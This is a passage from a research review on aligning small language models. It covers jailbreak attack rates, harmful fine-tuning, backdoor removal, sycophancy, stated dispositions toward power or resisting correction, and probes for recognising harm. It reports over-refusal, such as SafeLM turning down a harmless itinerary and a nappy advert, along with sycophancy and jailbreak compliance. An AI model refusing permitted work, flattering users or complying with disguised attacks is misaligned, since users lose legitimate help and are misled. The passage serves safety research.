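Filtering alone made things worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Each later addition helped, but the tags worked only if the researchers introduced them early. When they introduced the tags during fine-tuning instead, attack success was about 30%.

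The range from 43.8% to about 8% is large for models of one size, but the table measures how well refusals survive later training, not how well they survive a clever prompt. Safety training also seems to make the finished model, SafeLM, refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless but sensitive requests, but a later group found plenty of it on ordinary ones. SafeLM declined to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan on the grounds that it would be culturally inappropriate, and it wouldn't help advertise nappies because they are a children's product.

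### Teaching a model to check itself

That later group, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), argues in *Beyond Safe Data* that even perfectly clean pretraining data wouldn't be enough. They made their case using a 135-million-parameter model and an invented world of drugs and outcomes. In this world, asking what a drug does counts as harmless, even when the answer is heart failure, but asking which drug causes heart failure counts as harmful.

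The researchers deleted every training text that answered the harmful kind of question. When an attacker supplied the first word of the reply, the model still answered 30.6% of those questions correctly, and 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Its training data still included the fact that a certain drug causes heart failure, and it had learned from harmless examples how to go from an outcome back to a drug, so it could combine the two. Deleting every mention of a bad outcome fixed the problem but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

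Their alternative is to train the model to assess text as it generates it. They cut each pretraining document into pieces of up to 100 words. A small classifier labels each piece safe or unsafe, along with the type of harm if there is one, and they insert the label right after the piece. An unsafe label comes with a marker that ends the document, so the model learns to stop there. The example answers in post-training have the same labels. A model trained this way regularly assesses what it has just written and can stop partway through a harmful answer.

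In the invented world, this cut the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% without reducing accuracy. The main experiment used 1.7B models and 100 billion tokens of real web text. The table gives the share of harmful requests the models complied with under two attacks. One attack appends a string of odd characters to the prompt, and the other writes the first 20 characters of the reply.

| Where the model saw safety labels | Odd characters, DirectHarm4 | Odd characters, AdvBench | Attacker starts the reply |
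|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from post-training. Labels in pretraining help only when combined with it, and then they remove a good part of the remaining harm. The model with both was about as capable as the one with neither, and a judge rated it slightly more helpful on 300 everyday requests (96.0% against 93.7%, with SafeLM at 88.7%). But few everyday requests look harmful, so they are an easy test of over-refusal.

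The protection is weaker for a model that anyone can download. A company that controls the fine-tuning can mix about 30 of its own examples into a customer's data and prompt the model to start each reply with a safety check. With these measures, fine-tuning on harmful answers raised the rate of harmful responses to only 7%, compared with 79.5% without them. Many small models are open, so their developers can't control how they are fine-tuned.

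### Post-training for models of 1B to 3B

Few developers can afford to pretrain a model again, so methods that start from a finished model matter more in practice. *EASE* starts with 1.5B and 3B models that already refuse plain requests and trains them to reason about safety only where they are weak.

In the first phase, a 14B reasoning model receives a harmful prompt and a written policy for that type of harm, reasons about the prompt, and answers. A filter removes any harmful answers. The small model then trains on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers without the policy, so it has to learn the policy from the examples. This makes it safer but slow, because it now reasons about everything, including arithmetic.

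The second phase fixes that. The researchers attack the original small model with 10,000 disguised requests, take 1,500 of the ones that fool it, and pair them with reasoning from the teacher. They add 1,000 plain harmful requests with immediate refusals and 1,750 ordinary tasks with immediate answers. The model learns from this mixture to reason when a prompt resembles the ones that used to fool it and to reply immediately otherwise.

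On WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 disguised requests, *EASE* cut the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B from 42.8% to 6.9%. Refusal training on the same harmful prompts lowered it to 23.3%, and making the model reason about every request lowered it to 11.7%. The *EASE* model lost less than half a point on general knowledge. It reasoned about roughly 80% of the disguised requests and none of the ordinary tasks. The 3B version of Qwen2.5 started slightly worse, at 46.7%, and finished at 5.4%, so doubling the size made little difference before or after training.

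If a model needed about 4B parameters to resist disguised requests like these, a 1.5B model shouldn't be able to get attack success down to 6.9%. That result somewhat overstates the model's robustness, since the 1,500 training attacks came from the same collection as the test. But attack success also fell on prompts from other sources, from 32.2% to 11.9% on harmful requests from real ChatGPT conversations and from 40% to 2% against an attacker model that keeps rewriting its prompt. The main results don't include a test of harmless requests that look dangerous. A model that has learned to treat role-play as a warning sign may now refuse some innocent fiction.

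Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, went further and did without a teacher's answers. They used four models between 1B and 2B, and first fine-tuned each on about 15,600 harmful questions and answers to wipe out its existing safety training. Then they ran a loop called Self-MOA:

1. Two helper models expand a set of harmful prompts and disguise their intent.
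2. The small model writes several replies to each prompt.
3. An 8B model scores the replies for safety and a 13B model scores them for helpfulness.
4. The program pairs up replies with different scores. Once it has about 1,000 pairs, it trains the small model on them using a version of DPO that weighs safety at 0.99 and helpfulness at 0.01.
5. The next round attacks the updated model, building on the disguises that worked.

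After five to eight rounds of training, the models' safety scores on harmful prompts had improved by 41.2%, and their helpfulness scores on those prompts had fallen by 9.4%. Some of that loss is desirable, because the scoring model had been counting compliance with harmful prompts as helpfulness. On safe prompts, helpfulness fell by 4.1%. The models were also 17.1% safer than models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled comparisons, despite using between a sixth and an eleventh as much data.

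These percentages are changes in an automatic score, so they can't be compared with the attack success rates above. Saha and colleagues also started with models they had deliberately made unsafe, and they warn that results may differ for models with their safety training intact. Still, the experiment bears on the argument that small models can't teach themselves. Zhang's 8B model went wrong when it trained on its own rewritten answers, but in Self-MOA, much smaller models wrote their own answers and improved, with larger models as judges. Small models may lack good judgement more than the ability to learn from it.

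### Mislabelled training data

The human-labelled data that Self-MOA beat may have been a weak baseline. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the safety of answers in two popular collections of human comparisons. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which appears to be closely related to the data in Saha and colleagues' comparison, the preferred answer was unsafe in 82.2% of pairs, since the labellers had only picked the safer of two answers. In Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. In one example, the rejected answer was a polite refusal to give out a senator's home address.

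People preferred a safe answer over an unsafe one in only 11.8% of the 92,840 pairs. A developer who used the rest as safety data would often be training a model to comply, or at least not to refuse. If small models trained on such data behave badly, there is reason to suspect the data before their size.

### A better recipe at three sizes

Kumar and colleagues also provide what looks like the best evidence against the training view. They kept the clean pairs and asked whether the order in which a model sees them matters. For each prompt, they let the untrained model write an answer and measured how close it was in meaning to the safe and unsafe answers in the pair:

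$$m = \cos(a, s) - \cos(a, u)$$

Here $a$, $s$ and $u$ are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the model's own answer, the safe answer and the unsafe one. The cosine is higher when two answers are more alike. A high $m$ means the model already leans towards the safe answer, so the pair is easy.

Training then runs in three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest. Each stage starts with its easiest pairs and adds harder ones, quickly at first and then more slowly, so about half the pairs are available a quarter of the way through. DPO penalises a model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. This method updates the reference after each stage, which lets the model build on what it has just learned.

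On three models with 8B or 9B parameters, this cut the average rate of harmful responses on unfamiliar test sets from 23.5% under ordinary DPO to 9.9%. On Qwen3 models, it improved on ordinary DPO by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7B, 13 at 4B and 29 at 8B. A better training method seems to help larger models far more, as one would expect if the smallest model lacked the capacity to benefit.

The final results don't fit that explanation. With the new recipe, all three sizes were about equally safe, responding harmfully to between 2% and 8% of requests. The gain over ordinary DPO grew with model size because ordinary DPO did worse on the bigger models. At 1.7B, ordinary DPO already kept the harmful response rate below 10%, so there was little to fix. If anything, the 1.7B model was as easy to make safe as the 8B one.

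The case isn't strong, because Kumar and colleagues trained each size only once, with the same settings. Also, a different developer had removed the original refusals from the 8B model, so it may have been harder to retrain for reasons unrelated to size. The experiment still shows a risk of testing alignment methods only on small models to save money. Someone who had tried this method only at 1.7B would have seen a gain of 1.6 points and probably dropped it.

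### Where capacity still seems to matter

Even researchers who improve small models through training tend to regard capacity as an obstacle. *EASE*, which holds that small models have little capacity to spare for refusal training, also reports that smaller reasoning models taught a 1.5B student better than larger ones did. Its explanation is that a small student can't follow the reasoning of a much stronger teacher. But a 7B teacher was too weak and sometimes produced harmful answers itself.

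That is plausible, but the comparison involved one student and 250 test prompts. Without a larger student, it can't show that the difficulty comes from the student's small size. If size is the cause, it looks like a limit on what the student can learn from a particular teacher, and a developer can get around that by choosing another teacher.

*Beyond Safe Data* has more direct evidence that size matters. Li, Tang and colleagues repeated their experiment at 135M, 360M, 1.7B and 4B parameters. At every size, attacks succeeded least often against the models that saw safety labels in both pretraining and post-training. Among models that saw the labels only in post-training, the ability to tell safe text from unsafe improved rapidly with size, apparently because larger models learned the distinction from fewer examples. Labels throughout pretraining narrowed the gap between small and large models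 by giving the small ones many more examples, so a developer can partly make up for a model's small size with more labeled data.

Failure to generalise is a weaker sign of limited capacity, because very large models fail in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), trained older Claude models on cases much like those in one test of misbehaviour. Scores on that test improved, but results on separate audits did not. Training the models to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalised better. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A 1B model that refuses the requests it was trained to refuse, but complies when they are disguised in a new way, has a problem that frontier developers have not solved either.

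### Models under 1B

None of these studies presents a model under 1B that resists attacks, refuses the right requests and is still capable. The closest is a 360M model in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained on 25 billion tokens with safety labels every 100 words. Under the odd-characters attack, it complied with only 0.7% of AdvBench requests and 4.4% of DirectHarm4 requests. When the attacker wrote the start of the reply, it complied with 21.2% of requests. The model may also have done well partly because it couldn't write a coherent harmful answer, a possibility Li, Tang and colleagues raise about their small models in general.

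The 1.7B model trained with safety labels isn't very capable. It scored 28% on a strict test of following instructions, but the version without the labels scored 27%, so the labels don't explain the low score. Both were pretrained on 100 billion tokens, a twentieth of what Google used for Gemma 2 2B. A model under 1B trained with these methods and a commercial amount of pretraining would be a much fairer test of whether half a billion parameters are too few for robust alignment.

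## The view that each behaviour has its own relation to size

In October 2026, Canale proposed treating alignment as several different quantities, each of which may change with model size in its own way. The two views above both treat it as a single property that a small model either can or can't have. Some earlier studies found that larger models flatter users more and are easier to corrupt with poisoned training data. Others found that larger models are better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matches how often they are right. People have used findings like these to argue that alignment in general gets harder or easier with size, but Canale treats them as measurements of different quantities.

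*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), which tracked several kinds of AI risk as models grew, gives this view some independent support. Risks connected with capability and influence rose during pretraining, while adversarial risks did not. If behaviours differ in this way, a model could be large enough for one behaviour but too small for another.

### The burden law

Canale's hypothesis is that the alignment burden, the training needed to bring one behaviour to its target, follows a power law:

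$$B(N) = a N^{\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the model's size, $a$ sets the overall level of the burden, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the burden changes with size. Each behaviour has its own $a$ and $\alpha$. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the burden by $10^{\alpha}$. If we measure the burden in compute, the larger model needs about 3.2 times as much compute when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and about 16 times as much when $\alpha$ is 1.2.

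Both of those are increases, but the developer of the larger model is also spending more on everything else. If both models learn from the same amount of text, pretraining the larger one takes ten times the compute. What matters is then the burden relative to size:

$$\frac{B(N)}{N} = a N^{\alpha - 1}$$

With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, alignment's share of the budget falls to about a third of what it was. With an $\alpha$ of 1.2, it grows by nearly 60%. The share stays the same when $\alpha$ is exactly 1, so Canale uses 1 as the threshold, saying that "scaling helps" below it and that the developer builds up "alignment debt" above it. The threshold depends on the pretraining budget, though. If the developer also gave the larger model ten times as much text, pretraining would take a hundred times the compute, and the threshold would be 2.

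For small models it is easier to count training examples. Each example takes compute in proportion to the model's size, so the number of examples needed scales with size to the power $\alpha - 1$. If $\alpha$ is 1, every size needs the same number of examples. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a model a tenth of the size needs about three times as many, which is inconvenient but possible.

A power law implies no minimum size, because under it the training needed to reach the target is finite for any model, however small. If there were a minimum, the law would break down at some size, where no amount of training would reach the target.

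Canale also proves that if a burden is the sum of several parts with different exponents, it curves upwards on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a straight line fitted to the middle of the curve underestimates the burden at both ends. Canale is mainly concerned with models larger than anyone has measured, but extrapolating from measurements of 7B to 72B models down to 0.5B would produce the same error.

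### One recipe at seven sizes

Canale ran a preregistered experiment to measure some exponents, publishing the targets, the code and the rules for interpreting the results before scoring any model on the test questions. The models were the base versions of Qwen2.5, which have had no post-training, in seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B. Each question offered two answers, A and B, and the score depended on which letter the model assigned the higher probability.

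| Behaviour | Example | What counts as a failure | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize | Choosing the false answer | At most 10% |
| Stated dispositions | Whether the model would like to run a small country | Choosing power, wealth, survival or resistance to correction | At most 5% |
| Sycophancy | A journalist who distrusts language research asks if it will do good | Matching the view of the person asking | At most 55% |

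The sycophancy target is so high because the reference level for agreement is 50%. To correct sycophancy, Canale asked the model each question without the personal introduction, then trained it to give the same answer when the introduction was included. For the other two behaviours, Canale trained the model on the right answers.

Canale used the same recipe at every size, leaving the original weights unchanged and training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts what the model does. The adapter held 0.3% of the parameters at 72B and just under 2% at 0.5B. Canale tested the model after 32 examples, 64, and so on. The burden was the smallest number of examples at which the model met the target and then met it again at the next test.

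In addition, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, could not fall by more than 2 percentage points. Canale used 500 of its questions, so the limit allowed a net loss of ten correct answers. For sycophancy, the model also had to answer A between 30% and 70% of the time, which ruled out a model that picks the same letter whatever the question.

Most model sizes had three runs with different random seeds, but the 72B model had only one. All 67 runs, including those for the backdoor experiment, took a total of 68 hours of GPU time.

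### The exponents

These are the results, with the burden counted in compute:

| Behaviour | $\alpha$ | Interval | Canale's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Sycophancy with two more runs at 72B | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 | Undetermined |

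The intervals are wider than the usual 95% intervals because they allow for five analyses at once. The usual intervals are −0.39 to 0.22 for truthfulness and 0.36 to 0.60 for dispositions. A behaviour gets the "scaling helps" label only if its whole interval lies below 0.9.

A model ten times larger needed roughly a tenth as many examples to become truthful enough, and about 30% as many to correct its stated dispositions. For sycophancy the estimate is around 70 to 80% as many, but the data are also compatible with no difference. The effect of size on removing the planted backdoor is undetermined too, because training without the backdoor's trigger removed it too rarely for Canale to fit a curve.

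The two extra sycophancy runs show how much the result can depend on a single seed. In the original 72B run, the rate of agreement hovered around the target and settled below it only after 2,048 to 4,096 examples. The two new runs settled below it after 128 to 256. Canale added them after seeing the other results, so 0.89 remains the official estimate, but the original run now looks like a fluke.

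The truthfulness result has a different weakness. Before any correction, the 72B model gave false answers 12% of the time and the 0.5B model 53%, so reaching 10% required a drop of 2 points for the larger model and 43 for the smaller. Canale tried setting the target at half of each model's starting rate instead. This raised the exponent from 0.09 to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00, and truthfulness became undetermined. The first exponent is 0.09 here because this check did not require a second successful test. The exponent for dispositions hardly changed, going from 0.48 to 0.44, because models of every size had started between 37% and 48%.

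A minimum size still depends on the absolute target, because a false answer misleads the user no matter how many more the model used to give. The relative target mostly helps explain why the large model reaches the absolute target so easily, since pretraining has already brought it close.

Most of the benefit of size came from the bottom of the range. When Canale left out the models below 3B, the exponents rose to 0.18 for truthfulness and 0.71 for dispositions. At 72B, the local exponents were an estimated 1.15 and 0.99, though both are very uncertain. So going from half a billion parameters to a few billion greatly reduced the number of examples needed, but going from 32B to 72B may not have reduced it at all. People who believe in a minimum size would expect something like this, and the results for the smallest models fit that view even better.

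### The smallest models

Qwen2.5-0.5B met its target in one of its six truthfulness and disposition runs. It failed the other five because it lost ability while Canale was correcting it, which happened at no other size. This is a minimum size in the third sense, below which a model can learn the behaviour only by getting worse at other things.

Canale then registered a replication on five Qwen3 base models, from 0.6B to 14B, using the same code and rules. The exponent was −0.53 for truthfulness (interval −1.33 to 0.00) and 0.30 for dispositions (−0.43 to 0.82), so both again counted as "scaling helps". But Qwen3-0.6B never met either target within 2,048 examples. Canale reports no such failure at the next size up in either family.

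For this recipe and these targets, that puts a minimum somewhere between about 0.5B and 1.7B parameters, much lower than 4B. This is better evidence than the plateau in *aiXamine* because every size went through the same correction.

The result depends heavily on the 2-point limit. If Canale ignores the loss of accuracy, the Qwen3 exponent for dispositions rises to 0.59 and the behaviour becomes undetermined. If Canale keeps the limit but leaves out the 0.6B model, the exponent is 0.85, with an ordinary 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.20. This means that Qwen3 models above the smallest size needed about the same number of examples whatever their size. That pattern, with a failure only at the smallest size, looks more like a step than a power law, so it fits the burden law poorly. The Qwen2.5 results fit the law better. Their exponent for dispositions stayed between 0.42 and 0.61 in every variation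 Canale had registered, including one without the accuracy limit.

A model may forget things while learning to choose the right letter because it is full and has to overwrite old information to learn anything new. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, and developers now train small models for so long that they approach this limit. Pretraining makes the best use of compute at around 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, but some small models get up to 60,000, according to sources the paper cites, including Alibaba's report on Qwen3.

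Marek and colleagues showed this with tiny models trained on English and Spanish. They trained one model on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then trained both on more Spanish while penalising changes to their predictions on earlier text. The lightly trained model got better at Spanish and no worse at English, but the heavily trained one could not improve its Spanish without getting worse at English.

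This probably doesn't explain Canale's result, because the corrections contain so little information. Two thousand right answers to two-choice questions come to at most 2,000 bits, and by the estimate above a 0.5B model can store at least a billion. Even a full model should be able to make room for that. The more likely cause is the way the training changes the model, which a developer can do something about.

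One remedy for forgetting is replay, mixing text like the original pretraining data into the new training. Marek and colleagues have the model write this text, and penalise the model for changing its predictions on that text. When they taught Llama-3.2-1B a hardware description language, its general knowledge scores fell with ordinary training but barely changed with the penalty. In their small models, replay reduced forgetting more than greater size did, although larger models still forgot less.

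In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to Canale's. They trained adapters on four post-trained Qwen2.5 models at the same learning rate as Canale, using 1,000 examples of tasks such as writing headlines or simplifying text. The table shows the average points lost on six general tests, with negative numbers indicating gains.

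| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter training | 9.3 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 |
| With web text and a penalty for drifting | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

With plain training, the 14B model lost over twice as much as the 1.5B model and ended up worse than the 1.5B model had been at the start. Bai and colleagues found the reverse with RLHF, where only the small models lost ability. Adding one passage of web text per example, along with the penalty, removed nearly all of the loss, but the models also learned somewhat less of the new tasks.

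Canale's larger models kept their accuracy without such precautions, presumably because learning to choose a letter disturbs a model less than learning to write headlines does. Riemer and colleagues didn't test a 0.5B model, so nobody knows whether their method would let a model that small overcome the limit Canale found. Testing this would take little compute, since all 30 runs of the Qwen3 replication took 2.5 hours of GPU time. Until someone does, the failures of the 0.5B and 0.6B models could be due to the training recipe.

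### Sycophancy by size

How badly a model behaves before correction is a poor guide to how hard it is to correct. Among the uncorrected Qwen2.5 models, agreement with the user rose from 61% at the smallest size to 96% at the largest, while false answers fell from 53% to 12%. But two of the three runs at 72B brought agreement down to 55% with at most 256 examples, although the uncorrected rates alone would suggest that sycophancy becomes harder to control as models grow.

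The smallest model's 61% is also weak evidence of good behaviour. It gave false answers to 53% of the truthfulness questions, which is no better than guessing. A model this weak may fail to connect the user's introduction with the question that follows.

The rise with size matches an earlier finding by Perez and colleagues, recounted in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), that larger models more often repeat the answer a user prefers. Canale used question sets that Perez and colleagues had written, so the match isn't independent confirmation. The 2,000 test items for sycophancy also come from only 55 questions, each asked by several imaginary people. Most of the rise came from questions about politics. On questions about philosophy and language research, agreement with the user was already close to its maximum by 1.5B to 3B parameters.

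The trend reverses with factual questions. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 instruction-tuned models, the smallest with 1B parameters, on about 42,000 trivia and science questions. They asked each question on its own, then again with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The sycophancy rate, which is the share of correct answers that a model no longer gave the second time, fell as models got larger.

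However, all 14 models were less accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer, and the wording made a large difference. The most damaging version was "we think the answer is X", which presents the mistake as something the user and the model already agree on. It cut average accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. Larger models were also no better than small ones at recovering from their own mistakes.

The two sets of results are compatible. Political questions often have no right answer, so there is little to stop a larger model that is better at inferring the user's views from agreeing with them. On factual questions, a larger model is more likely to have learned the answer, which can keep it from agreeing with a user who is wrong. The models also differed in training, since Canale's had no post-training.

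Other tests also give conflicting results. *SyPS* (2026) measures how much a model's answers shift with social cues in the prompt. The largest model tested, Llama-3.3-70B, shifted least, but models between 7B and 14B differed widely. In *SycoPhantasy* (2026), small models that can read images scored pictures of fantasy characters. Smaller models were more sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of size, apparently across only six models. Another study of image-reading models, which Canale cites, found that visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% in the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL to 95.3% in the 72B version.

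So even "sycophancy" may be too broad a category to have one relation to size. Canale's framework allows for this, because each exponent is specific to a behaviour, training method and test. But this makes the law much less useful for prediction. A developer can't use a single exponent for sycophancy to predict how hard it will be to correct in a 1B model, because the answer depends on the kind of sycophancy.

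### Two-choice answers and real conversations

A model that picks the right letter may still say the wrong thing in a conversation, and Canale didn't test free-form answers. Part of what the models learned may have been how to take a two-choice test. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by an average of 16 points, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. The two behaviours may have something in common, so that correcting one partly corrects the other, or a base model may get better at any test in this format with practice. Training against sycophancy used the same format but barely affected the other two behaviours, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

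The experiment also provides little evidence about robustness. Nobody attacked the models, and the questions didn't test whether they would refuse harmless requests. Canale tried out a jailbreak category during development but dropped it before registering the study. Canale's separate reanalysis of adversarially trained classifiers gave an exponent of 0.60, but those models sorted text into categories and didn't hold conversations. The truthfulness test doesn't measure honesty, which requires a separate test such as the MASK benchmark.

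The burden counts the compute used for training but not the compute used to find the failures or check that they have gone. From 3B upwards, the checking alone took between 45% and 71% of the GPU time. The burden also covers only the case where a developer adds an adapter to a finished model. Li, Tang and colleagues got much better behaviour from a 360M model by putting safety labels into its pretraining data, which cannot be replicated with an adapter. The size at which Canale's corrections begin to fail may therefore be well above the size at which every method would.

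## Whether small models can recognise harm and represent values

A small model may answer a harmful request because its internal activations don't distinguish the request from a harmless one, or it may answer even though they do. The answers look the same in both cases, but the first failure would be much better evidence that the model is too small.

### How a probe works

As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property of the prompt from those numbers. Researchers take a few hundred prompts labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations $x$ at one layer, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score

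$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The model itself doesn't change. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe's high AUC can be misleading, because harmful prompts tend to contain words like "bomb" and the probe may have learned to detect little more than those words. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that were over 98% accurate on familiar kinds of prompt were 15 to 99 percentage points less accurate on new kinds.

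Even a probe that does detect harmfulness shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. The model may not use it when producing its answer. To find out, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. A low AUC doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

### Models of about 1B parameters

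The best evidence on small models comes from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), which covers 12 models with 0.5B to 1.3B parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. They include a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a version with refusals removed from each family. Llorente-Saguer fitted each probe on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then tested it partly on prompt collections not used for fitting.

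The mean AUC across the 12 models was 0.982, and the lowest was 0.970. Base models did about as well as instruction-tuned ones, so the distinction was present before safety training. Removing the refusals changed the AUC by no more than 0.003.

Such models vary widely in what they do with the information. In *SafeTune* (2026), Qwen3.5 0.8B gave harmful responses to 102 of 137 harmful prompts, Gemma 3 1B to 74 and Llama 3.2 1B to 10. The same Qwen model looked much safer in Deniz and colleagues' tests, so the exact rates depend on the test. But probes detect harm almost equally well in all three families at about this size, so differences in recognition are unlikely to explain the gap between 10 and 102 harmful responses.

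### Requests that only look harmful

Llorente-Saguer's harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so differences in topic and style could have helped the probe separate them. Requests about the same thing are harder to separate, such as analysing a malicious program after an attack and adapting it for a new attack. For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) wrote 70 such pairs with help from language models and checked each by hand.

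Schwarz trained probes on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts in five models between 7B and 32B. The probes reached AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on similar prompts, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. At the threshold set beforehand, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones. The Llama 3.1 8B probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

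New probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested, so the earlier result doesn't prove that the models failed to represent it. The original probes had learned to detect dangerous subjects, which was enough to separate the prompts they were trained on.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares probes with a classifier given only the prompt's text. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words, the text classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, while probes on four base models reached 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, which different people wrote using a different method, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't.

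The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, did best on both tests. Among the smaller models, OR-Bench results did not clearly improve with size, and a 7B maths model beat an 8B and a 14B model. With only one model at each size, these results are weak evidence that size helps with the harder cases. Neither Schwarz nor Tsatsos tested anything below 7B, so a 1B model's near-perfect score on easier prompts doesn't show how it would do on theirs.

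### Languages with little training data

Languages that are rare on the web offer a related test, because models of any size learn less about them. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models of 7B to 9B parameters on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in common languages such as English and Japanese, and 43.9% in rare ones such as Yoruba and Khmer.

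Yet a probe direction learned from the common languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. Harmful requests in rare languages scored lower along this direction, so fewer reached the level associated with refusal. When the researchers pushed the activations further along the harmful direction, many of the refusals returned. They concluded that the models recognised the harm but failed to act on it.

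Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless requests in that test were too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. They trained probes in English and applied them to nine other languages. With unrelated harmless prompts, the probes' AUC on Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. With XSTest's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones, it was 0.997 in English but 0.786 in Swahili, 0.791 in Telugu and 0.561 in Amharic, which is close to chance. An 8B model from another family gave similar results.

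Bad translation doesn't explain all of this, because the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally good, yet the loss in Telugu was five to ten times as large as in the other two. The tokenizer may be part of the cause, since it splits Telugu and Amharic words into many pieces.

The two findings are consistent if a model that has learned little of a language can still recognise an obviously harmful request but struggles to tell harmful requests from harmless ones on similar topics. A model with few parameters could similarly refuse to give bomb-making instructions but misjudge questions about the history of bombs. So far this is only an analogy, because all four models in the two studies had between 7B and 9B parameters.

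### From recognition to refusal

Safety training seems mostly to connect a model's recognition of harm to refusal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models of 1B to 27B parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's activations separately. The researchers probed both parts for harmfulness and measured how much each raised the probability of words that begin a refusal.

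Instruction tuning did not systematically improve the probes, but in all 18 pairs it made the MLPs push harder towards refusal on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

Weng and colleagues then tested whether the two parts work together. They copied attention outputs from harmful prompts into the processing of matched harmless ones, and Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 11 in 100 to 39. When they also restored the original outputs of some later MLPs, the number fell to 14. In Gemma 4 12B, refusals rose from 14 to 58, then fell to 16. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3.5-9B and in models that reasoned before answering.

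Other work also separates recognising harm from responding to it. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are most alike in the middle layers and diverge in the late ones. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting a small set of parameters greatly reduced harmful answers, and that producing such answers can be separated from recognising harm.

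Refusal may also depend on only part of what a model represents about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of OLMo-3-7B's activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping more of the moral content shifted the model's moral judgements further, but it shifted refusals little more than swapping a single direction for harm did. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral content.

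That pattern does not hold in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal seemed to draw on moral content broadly, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear. Where the pattern does hold, an assistant could have quite a rich sense of right and wrong and still refuse by a crude rule.

Models may not recognise much more harm than they refuse. A probe can catch more harmful prompts than the model refuses simply by flagging more prompts overall, including harmless ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) controls for this by letting the monitor flag only as many benign prompts as the model refuses. Under this limit, the monitors did no better than the refusals. Some of the apparent gap between recognition and refusal may therefore come from different thresholds. Training can change the model's threshold for refusal without adding parameters, but that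 won't make the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

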